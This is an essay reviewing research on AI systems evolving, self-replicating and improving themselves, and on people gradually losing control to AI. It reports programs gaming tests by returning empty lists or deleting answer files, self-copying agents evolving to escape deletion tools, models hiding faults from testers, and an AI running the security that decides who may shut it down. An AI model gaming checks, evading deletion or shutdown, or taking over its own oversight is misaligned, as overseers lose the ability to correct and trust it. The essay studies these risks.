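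In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two situations that Hendrycks had treated as one. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which AIs reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, AIs compete in an open environment, and those best at spreading become more common.

AI developers already often use selection to improve their systems. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions given to a language model and keep the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning.

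Breeding can also go wrong because selection favors whatever passes the test, even if the breeder wanted something else. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers used an evolutionary program called GenProg to repair a faulty number-sorting program. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed by making the program always return an empty list. In another case, the test compared outputs with correct answers stored in files, and a candidate program deleted the files, giving itself and all its rivals perfect scores. People fixed both faults once they noticed them, which is easier in a laboratory than after a release.

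Müller and colleagues think AI breeders will gradually lose control because they select for intelligence, which could help an AI deceive them or escape. Farmers who breed cows for milk don't have this problem, since producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape. An AI also wouldn't have to be smarter than people to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

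Müller and colleagues also warn that partial control can make matters worse. Suppose that a security tool deletes 99% of a population of self-copying agents every day, and that one agent in a million has a quirk that makes the tool miss it. The survivors copy themselves until they fill the available computers again. After one day, about one agent in ten thousand has the quirk. After two days one in a hundred has it, and after three about half do. The agents that skipped their records took 283 days to reach the same share. Antibiotics cause resistance to spread in the same way. A tool that deleted every agent would leave nothing to adapt, which is why the researchers want control over AI reproduction to be complete.

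AI could also evolve much faster than living things do. An AI could pass on what it has learned, like the parent machine that Taylor and Dorin considered. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the biologist who thought animals could inherit acquired traits. People can already merge the learned parts of different models, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

Machines could also vary their copies on purpose. A language model might work out what ability would help it spread, find suitable code online and add it to its copies. In the example of the million agents, the agent that keeps no records came about by accident, but a capable agent could write one deliberately. Each machine could plan its successors with great foresight, but selection in the open environment would continue, and even a good designer's line would die out if its successors didn't spread.

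Müller and colleagues suggest that this could be a new major transition in evolution, a rare reorganisation of life such as the origin of complex cells or of many-celled animals. The early signs they cite are new ways for AI systems to pass on information and teams of agents that work as one unit. They acknowledge that AI has not crossed two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and limit open-ended evolution by deciding what to deploy. Open Forum objects that growing complexity and new forms of organisation also occur in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. That objection is sound, but the danger does not depend on whether this is a major transition, since parasites evolved in Tierra without one.

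Their main proposal is to prevent an AI from deploying or hosting a copy of itself unless a person approves. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material, requiring developers to record where each came from and review it before combining it with others. Routine testing would put deceptive AIs at a disadvantage. Ofria's experiment suggests that such tests would have to change often and follow whole lines of descent.

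### The dispute over how close this is

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in a 2025 paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*. They argued that AI is being domesticated, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. But they agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

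Boudry made the same case against *Evolvable AI* in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a shorter version of which PNAS published in 2026 as "Domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry pointed out that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. By that standard, the system is a breeding programme, however original the agents' changes are.

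Müller and colleagues had also argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, nobody is in charge of breeding it. Boudry replied that thousands of owners bred dogs without a central plan, and that their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He concluded that having many breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will turn out selfish. This is a good answer for AIs that run only if a person chooses to run them, but it doesn't cover an agent that could find computers for itself, because it would no longer have to suit anyone's taste.

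Boudry used chess computers as a counterexample to the claim that breeding machines for intelligence is risky. Programmers have selected them for skill for decades, and the machines are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This shows that a machine can become extremely capable without trying to escape. But playing chess well doesn't help a program copy itself or avoid deletion. Müller and colleagues are worried about abilities that would, such as writing software and breaking into computers.

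Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects an arms race like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AIs help hunt down the feral ones. But this comparison may be too optimistic. If LaBar and colleagues are right that computer viruses don't seem to evolve, defenders have mostly had to keep up with human programmers. AIs that could redesign themselves might adapt much faster.

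In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible, because the outcomes could include the collapse of society. They said breeders would have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also noted that AI systems had already copied themselves in tests, though not as a result of evolution. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (October 2026), Bonifacic reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that self-replicating AI may come soon, but thought the threat less novel than it seems.

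In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry was unconvinced by the appeal to precaution because refusing a technology also does harm. He blamed excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also observed that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He argued that a language model has nothing to gain from deception, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

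Some selection for evasion can occur even while people choose which machines have successors. Ofria's programs became evasive because his test decided which of them could reproduce. AI companies also test their models and use the results to help decide which ones to release and build on. A model that happens to hide a fault from its testers is therefore somewhat more likely to have successors. The effect is probably weak so far, because companies produce few generations of models and can retrain the ones they catch.

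Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make that question something a regulator could check. They would examine a whole deployed system, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its memories, tools, code or policies persist from one copy to the next.
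- It can change them.
- Something, such as a reward or success in the market, favours some versions over others.
- It has access to resources such as cloud computers, web browsers or robots.

Rana and Singh summed up the test as "Can this system become a lineage?" They would require developers to record the ancestry of each version, and would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised. The rules are clear, but most are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. A system with weak forms of all five properties might be harmless, while one that could copy itself very well might need only a little of the others to be dangerous.

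### What a move to open selection would look like

Boudry judges domestication by who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* applies this test to house cats, which count as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI could pass through a similar halfway stage. A gradual change in what makes some variants more common than others would be the sign to look for.

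If millions of people download a model because they like it, they are breeding it, even if it is bad for them, so a model's popularity is not evidence of open selection. Müller and colleagues see this differently and ask who was controlling whom when people bred stronger cannabis. But growers could still switch to a weaker plant, and the stronger one could not stop them. A single AI copying itself once in a test isn't evidence of open selection either, because it shows replication without selection among the copies.

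The clearest evidence would be a line of agents that copy themselves over many generations, with one variant becoming more common even as the computers' owners try to remove it. Investigators would also have to show that the variant succeeds because of something it inherits. They could capture agents before and after a deletion campaign, then run both groups against the same deletion tool in a sealed laboratory. If the later agents survived more often, and their offspring did too, the campaign would have selected for resistance. Investigators would also have to rule out a human author secretly improving the agents, and the ancestry records that Rana and Singh propose would help. Nobody in the PNAS exchange reports such a lineage.

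### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Selection might also join people and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a 2025 proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. The precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes merged. The microbes had reproduced separately, but after the merger they reproduced together, and selection acted on the pair.

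In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) used an experiment with bacteria to explain how such a partnership might form. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together glowed yellow. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the team picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. Both kinds survived when the team picked the yellowest wells instead, because a fast-growing green strain then made its whole well less likely to be picked.

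Rainey argued that people and AI could get into a similar position if parents passed copies of their personal AIs on to their children, much as they pass on genes. An AI that helped its family to have more children would then spread with them, and over time people and AIs would come to depend more on each other. The obvious difficulty is that a human generation takes decades and people replace their software every few years, so an AI that a child inherited at birth would be obsolete by the time the child had children.

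In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey suggested that businesses could provide a quicker route. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a similar company. The market would favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful descendants. Markets already select among companies, so this route needs no new laws or customs, only AI that can hold most of what makes a company work.

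Such a company would still need people, but it would tend to hire and keep those who followed the AI's routines. Rainey compares their possible future to that of mitochondria, the parts of a complex cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria descend from one of the two original microbes, but they have lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus. He argues that people could meet the same fate even though they created AI, because selection acts on the combination regardless of which partner made the other.

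## Why people might keep directing development, or hand it over

In Rainey's imagined companies, people would come under an AI's control without the AI attacking them. There is also no sudden takeover in the view that people will keep directing machine development, or in the view that they will gradually hand it over. Supporters of both views expect machines to do much of the work, and neither group thinks a machine has to want power. They disagree about whether people who leave the work to machines will still decide what it is for.

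### Why adoption takes longer than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continued human direction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still have major effects. They regard AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

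Their main reason is that a technology changes the world in stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan used programming as an example in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent large language models, companies build them into code editors, a few individuals use the editors to make simple apps, and eventually society adapts to extremely personalised software. A better model speeds up only the first stage, and it may not lead to a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

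Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight years to test it on patients. If AI cut the search to a week, that stage would be about two hundred times faster, but the total time would fall by only a third. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use clinical trials as an example, but they treat the delay as a problem for people to work on. They ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators might change.

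Kapoor and colleagues wrote the essay to announce a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They think many AI executives overlook this, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues also think existing institutions keep society stable but need serious reform, so they disagree with people who want to protect those institutions from any disruption.

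This argument is persuasive about hospitals but much less so about AI laboratories. A laboratory that builds a better coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without waiting for a regulator's approval or persuading a customer. Slow adoption elsewhere might hold the laboratory back indirectly, since it needs customers' money to buy chips, but it would not stop the laboratory from using each AI to build the next.

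Narayanan and Kapoor also limited how far ahead they looked. They described a world with AI far more advanced than today's and said they didn't know what would come after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Bostrom's argument is mostly about the period after the one they described.

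### Tasks that no program can mark

A better argument for human direction inside the laboratory is that AI may be harder to train to choose research questions than to solve problems with checkable answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics to a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind of text that led to correct ones. This works when a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

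In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this on two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to run the model and more for experiments. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, and the researchers who wrote the original then graded the agent's paper.

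The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after trying them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

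Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second run on one of the questions, with another company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably isn't specific to one system. Anthropic has since released newer models than the one Kirgis and colleagues mainly used, and the team plans to repeat the test. The result is good evidence that people still had to choose and judge the experiments in mid-2026, but it doesn't show whether they will keep doing so once machines can do it well.

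### What the "self" in self-improvement includes

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A loop can run without people only if some signal, such as a test score, replaces their judgement, and the loop is only as good as that signal. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound builds into a howl. Because copies of one model share the same training, he expects them to converge on the same tasks unless something supplies variety.

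Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a trend that could lead, "given enough compute", to an AI that builds its own successor unaided. Somebody has to pay for that compute. Whether AI improves itself depends on what the "self" includes. The model alone cannot yet do so, because a company must supply the chips, data and electricity. The whole company, with its staff and suppliers, does improve itself, as a car manufacturer does. In either case, many people could interrupt the process.

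But taking part in a process doesn't mean steering it. The bee in Butler's *Erewhon* helps a plant reproduce without planning what will grow. Engineers at a chip factory contribute to every training run on their chips, but they don't decide what the model learns.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a related objection to Narayanan, who seems to expect AI to make most of a chief executive's decisions. The objection is that people worked with their brains once machines replaced their muscles, but it is unclear what they will do once machines replace their brains too. However, the number of decisions people make may not show whether they are in control. Chief executives already leave nearly all decisions to their staff, and they still direct the company if they can overrule or dismiss those staff.

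### How developers could pass on control without meaning to

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) explains how people could lose that power over AI even if no machine wanted it. Bostrom's list of intermediate aims, such as survival, applies to machines with a fixed final goal. Estep thinks today's language models lack one and instead serve the passing goals of millions of users, so a model "contains goals as a river contains water". But developers already pursue nearly every aim on the list on the AI's behalf. The right-hand column below gives an example of how an AI might take over each job.

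| Aim | What developers do for the AI now | What the AI might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Guard it against attack and unauthorised shutdown | Run the security system that decides who may shut it down |
| Integrity | Stop outsiders from altering or copying it | Review proposed changes to its own training |
| Improvement | Train better versions | Plan and run the training |
| Resources | Raise money and buy chips and energy | Decide how much computing each project gets |

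Developers protect and improve their AI for ordinary commercial reasons, since a company whose model is stolen or out of date loses business. They use the AI to help with this work because it makes the work faster. In Estep's account, the AI picks up the habits of protecting and improving itself through its training and everyday work, although nobody sets out to teach them. As it becomes more capable, developers leave more of the work to it, and eventually the decisions as well.

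Estep compares this to a car that has both a self-driving system and manual controls. At first the person does all the driving and the system learns from every turn. It gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a car company would disconnect the pedals on purpose, whereas AI developers might hardly notice what they were giving up. He thinks the process has already begun at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code and engineers mainly direct and review it.

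The early steps of Estep's argument are hard to dispute, because AI companies openly protect, improve and find resources for their models. It doesn't follow that the AI will end up in charge. Even if an AI took over this work, it could still answer to people. Estep's conclusion requires people to lose either the ability or the wish to overrule the AI. He argues that reviewers can't properly check work that is beyond them, and that the owners of an AI that runs critical infrastructure might not want to turn it off. Both could easily happen, though a company could also refuse to delegate work it can't check.

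Estep is fairly relaxed about control passing to machines. He recommends that people merge with AI, and suggests that the major AI systems might do best to merge with one another. A reader could accept his account of how this would happen and still conclude that people should stop the process while they can.

### Losing influence because nobody needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had already described a gradual loss of control, but across society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people.

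If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, might make this worse, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

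Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people keep their wealth but lose most of their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Estep's argument requires AI to take on dispositions of its own, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI followed its instructions faithfully. Estep describes how developers inside a company could lose control of an AI. Customers, workers and voters might still force the company to change course, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these groups' influence to fade.

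People might notice that they are losing control to AI and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would put up no serious opposition. He borrows an image from the book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also points out that beliefs about an event can have large effects before it happens. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, long before any machine could take control.

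Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and they think automated policing could make protest less effective. But Jedlička is right that their scenarios leave little room for resistance that works. His own argument makes a smooth handover less likely, but it doesn't make continued human direction certain, because conflict could slow or speed up delegation to AI. A public backlash might persuade a government to limit what companies delegate, while fear of a rival country might persuade it to delegate more.

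### A laboratory that delegates one task at a time

Anthropic says its staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and then used agents that could write whole files. It says its agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Another laboratory might go further along the same path.

Suppose a laboratory at first uses its AI only to write code. A researcher suspects that training on longer tasks would make a model more persistent, and the AI writes the program that tests the idea. Even if the AI writes every line, the researcher still directs the work, because the researcher chose the question and will judge the answer. But the laboratory may already be making the arrangement harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If this laboratory hires no junior engineers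 for five years, it will have few people who could take over the coding again.

Next the AI runs the experiments, completing a thousand a week, and the researchers have time to read ten reports. They still set the questions, but the AI decides which results they see. If it ranks the results by a test the researchers designed, and they sometimes read a few of the other 990 at random, they remain in charge. If it chooses them by its own criteria, the researchers have handed over some of the direction of the work.

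Then the AI chooses the experiments, and each month the managers approve its plan. This step could hand most of the direction to the AI, but it doesn't have to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Managers who understand the plans, reject some of them and could give the work to someone else are still directing the laboratory, much as a funding agency directs scientists whose work it couldn't do itself. If they approve every plan because they can't tell a good one from a bad one, the AI is directing the research.

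The managers might also recognise a bad plan and approve it anyway, because sending it back would take six weeks and let a rival overtake them. Competition would then influence the laboratory's direction more than the managers or the AI would.

People could still direct development by deciding what counts as a better model. Boudry called the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeding programme because its designers had chosen the tests. If the laboratory let its AI choose the tests too, and nobody could effectively object, people would no longer be directing development in any useful sense.

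The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at judging experiments, so a laboratory that let them choose its research would probably have fallen behind. Laboratories then had a selfish reason to keep people in charge, which they will lose if AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Much of the evidence about delegation fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. Estep expects people to move from doing the work to reviewing it, and then to supervising it. A company's report that AI writes most of its code therefore does little to help decide between the two views. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would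 measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back.

A laboratory could test whether its managers still direct the research by hiding deliberately flawed plans among those its AI proposes and counting how many the managers catch. If they caught 18 of 20 one year and only 4 of 20 two years later, they would have largely lost the ability to direct the research. Counting rejections would be less informative, because managers might reject few plans when most are good. The laboratory could also run its research for a month without the AI. Progress would probably slow, but if the work stopped, the managers could no longer credibly threaten to replace the AI.

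Evidence could also come from outside the laboratory. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. If companies with close oversight kept their customers for years, that would count against the handover view, as would a costly legal limit on AI development that governments enforced and companies obeyed.

The best evidence won't be available until AI is good at open-ended research. People may be choosing the experiments now only because they are better at it, so this doesn't show that they would insist on choosing later. Suppose that future agents pass Kirgis and colleagues' test. If laboratories still had people choose the experiments, even though this slowed them down, that would strongly support the view that people will keep directing development. If laboratories gave the choice to AI within months and found that they couldn't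 take it back, Estep would probably be right.

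## Whether a machine can build something more capable than itself

Handing research over to AI would achieve little if a machine could never build anything more capable than itself. People have long had the intuition that it can't, because a maker can put into a product only what the maker already has, so the product should always be simpler than its maker. Manufacturing seems to support this, since a car factory is far more complicated than a car. Chess programs are an exception because they beat the people who write them, but they surpass their makers only at chess.

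### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann stated the intuition more exactly in the late 1940s. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of that machine, as well as equipment to read the description and carry it out, so it seems the builder must be more complex than what it builds. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, describes the contrast that interested him between living things, which replicate themselves and seem to grow more complex without limit, and factories, which make machines less complicated than themselves.

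Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a tank with an endless supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part. It has four components:

- The constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- The copier duplicates any description it receives.
- The controller switches the other two on and off.
- The description, which the machine stores on something like a strip of tape, specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

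To reproduce, the machine first runs its constructor, which follows the description to assemble a new constructor, copier and controller. Then it runs its copier, which duplicates the description. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. This is how von Neumann avoided an infinite regress. A description that specified everything in the new machine would have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on forever. His description leaves itself out, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way, decoding it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring, though biologists did not discover its structure until 1953.

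A small example shows how changes pass from one generation to the next. Let A be the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and L a lamp, which plays no part in reproduction. The offspring gets every part listed on the parent's strip, plus a copy of the strip.

| Parent's parts | Parent's strip | Offspring's parts | Offspring's strip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC | An exact copy |
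| ABC | ABCL | ABCL | ABCL | A new lamp, which later generations inherit |
| ABCL | ABC | ABC | ABC | The lamp disappears |
| ABC | AC | AC | AC | No copier, so the line soon ends |

A machine without a lamp can build one with a lamp if an accident adds instructions for the lamp to its strip. The information has to come from somewhere, but the builder's body need not be as complex as what it builds, because the same constructor can follow a longer strip and build a larger machine.

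Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things" rather than the number of parts, though he never defined it precisely. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his remark that above the critical level, machines building machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He made the remark in lectures in 1949, sixteen years before Good wrote of an intelligence explosion.

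A machine can copy itself without being able to build anything more complex. Langton's loops, patterns in a simulated grid, copy themselves with much simpler machinery than von Neumann's design, but they lack a constructor that can follow any description.

Such a constructor makes growth in complexity possible but does not guarantee it, as the artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin pointed out in 2000. Von Neumann worked out his design in detail as a pattern on a grid of cells, and almost any disturbance makes the pattern fall apart. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete version in 1995, with slightly altered rules. Its body takes up 6,329 cells and its strip 145,315, so there are a great many places where an accidental change would break something and few where it would add a new part.

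Von Neumann's argument removes the logical objection, but it doesn't explain where better descriptions come from. In evolution they come from accidents and selection, whereas a machine that designed its successor would have to write the description itself.

### Alexander's argument against an intelligence explosion

The old intuition that a machine cannot build something more capable than itself has a stricter form for machines that design deliberately. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proved that if one machine knows certain things about another, the first must rank above the second on a particular measure of intelligence.

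The measure applies to ideal machines that have forever to list everything they know, and it depends on how large an ordinal they can name. Ordinals continue past all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², and naming larger ones takes increasing ingenuity. Alexander represents ordinals by programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs for ordinals stands for the first ordinal larger than all of those, so one that prints the programs for every whole number stands for ω. A machine knows that certain programs stand for ordinals, and its level is the first ordinal larger than all of those ordinals.

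Suppose that machine M designs machine N, knows N's code, and knows that everything N believes is true. Alexander calls this knowledge total endorsement. Suppose too that N recognises the programs for all the whole numbers but none for ω or anything larger, so N's level is ω.

1. M knows N's code, so it can write a program that runs N and prints every program N recognises.
2. M knows that N is never wrong, so it knows that everything its program prints stands for an ordinal.
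3. M therefore knows that its own program stands for an ordinal too. That ordinal is ω, which N cannot name.
4. M's level must be higher than ω, so M ranks above N.

The same reasoning works whatever N's level is. It also means that machines could not go on forever designing successors they totally endorse, because each successor would rank below its maker and ordinals cannot decrease forever. For example, a countdown from ω must first drop to some whole number. If that number is a trillion, the countdown reaches zero in at most a trillion more steps.

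Alexander expects a good designer to endorse its successor in this sense, since the designer would write the successor's code and take care not to give it false beliefs. He cites the logician Kurt Gödel, who wrote that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Alexander concludes that his results count against an intelligence explosion, though they may not rule one out.

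The assumption about true beliefs fails when a machine finds its successor by generating and testing candidates. Suppose it generates a thousand candidates, gives each one 500 problems with known answers, and keeps the one that gets 480 right. The machine has the winner's code, but it knows that the winner makes mistakes, and it can't tell which of the winner's untested beliefs are true. It therefore doesn't endorse the winner in Alexander's sense, so his theorem doesn't limit how intelligent the winner can be. AI companies are in a similar position, because they have every number in their models' networks, but nobody can vouch for everything the models believe. The drawback of this method is that a machine that can't vouch for its successor's beliefs probably can't vouch for its successor's goals either.

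Even for a successor that its maker endorses, the ranking ignores speed, which is a large part of Bostrom's case. The machines have unlimited time to think, so one that reasons a million times faster ranks no higher for it. A successor can also learn things that its designer never knew. Alexander gives the designer everything the successor has observed before comparing them, but a designer without that information might well rank lower. He also found an exception in which two machines each write part of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the successor could be more intelligent than both.

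### Proving that a change helps, or testing it

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving machine that would rely on proof instead of trial and test. His Gödel machine, which he described in 2007, could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would be beneficial. It remains theoretical because such proofs can almost never be obtained. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite two results from logic that limit them. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving that its own reasoning is sound, so a machine cannot fully certify a successor that reasons as it does.

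There is a practical difficulty too, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, illustrate with a tool for testing code. It sounds useful, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent working in another, and only a trial will tell. They therefore replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. Each round has four steps:

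1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

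The team ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of bugs and feature requests from real Python software, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. The team also ran the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two other language models.

| Problems and language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
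| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

This is a real, though limited, case of machines building something better than themselves. Agents wrote every change, such as editing files more precisely, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The improvements also helped the agents make further ones, since progress soon levelled off when the team had the first agent make all the changes. Keeping the whole archive also mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a machine that required proof of benefit would probably have rejected both.

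But the language model that handled all the agents' reasoning never changed. The agents improved only the tools and routines around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think agents could one day rewrite the model's training as well, but they did not try this because of the cost. They also chose the tests and wrote the procedure for picking parents, which the agents could not alter. A later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves its evaluators alongside its agents, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang.

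The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the best commercial systems of the time. Luck probably accounts for part of the measured gain, because picking the top scorer from many agents on a short test favors those that happened to do well. The winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search and 30.7% on the full set.

### The introspection threshold

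Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that self-improving systems stall because they have too little information about themselves. They propose a threshold like von Neumann's. His machine needed a complete description of its structure, and they argue that a self-improving AI needs a complete description of how it functions, good enough for it to simulate itself and predict what a change would do. They call this ability introspection, meaning a kind of computation, not consciousness.

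Programs with this ability can exist because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and work on it. The simplest examples are quines, programs that print their own code. Like von Neumann's machine, a quine uses one piece of text twice, as a template and as the text that fills it. The program that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe reads its own code and simulates itself for a limited number of steps, since an unlimited simulation might never finish. It then scores the result and outputs a modified version, which can do the same.

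Within their mathematical model, they prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program must carry a full description of itself. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a system needs introspection to keep improving itself. They also do not claim that a system past the threshold would necessarily get better, because this also depends on how well it judges its own changes.

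A survey of today's language models found only limited self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models the same year and found no sign of such an advantage. Models that revise their own answers without outside feedback tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. There is also no good evidence that a deployed model can inspect the numbers in its own network, and there are far too many of them to fit into the text it can read at once.

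Models can also deteriorate over generations if each one trains on text that earlier ones wrote. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat this as a separate problem from the similar decline von Neumann expected below his threshold, because it would affect even a machine with perfect self-knowledge.

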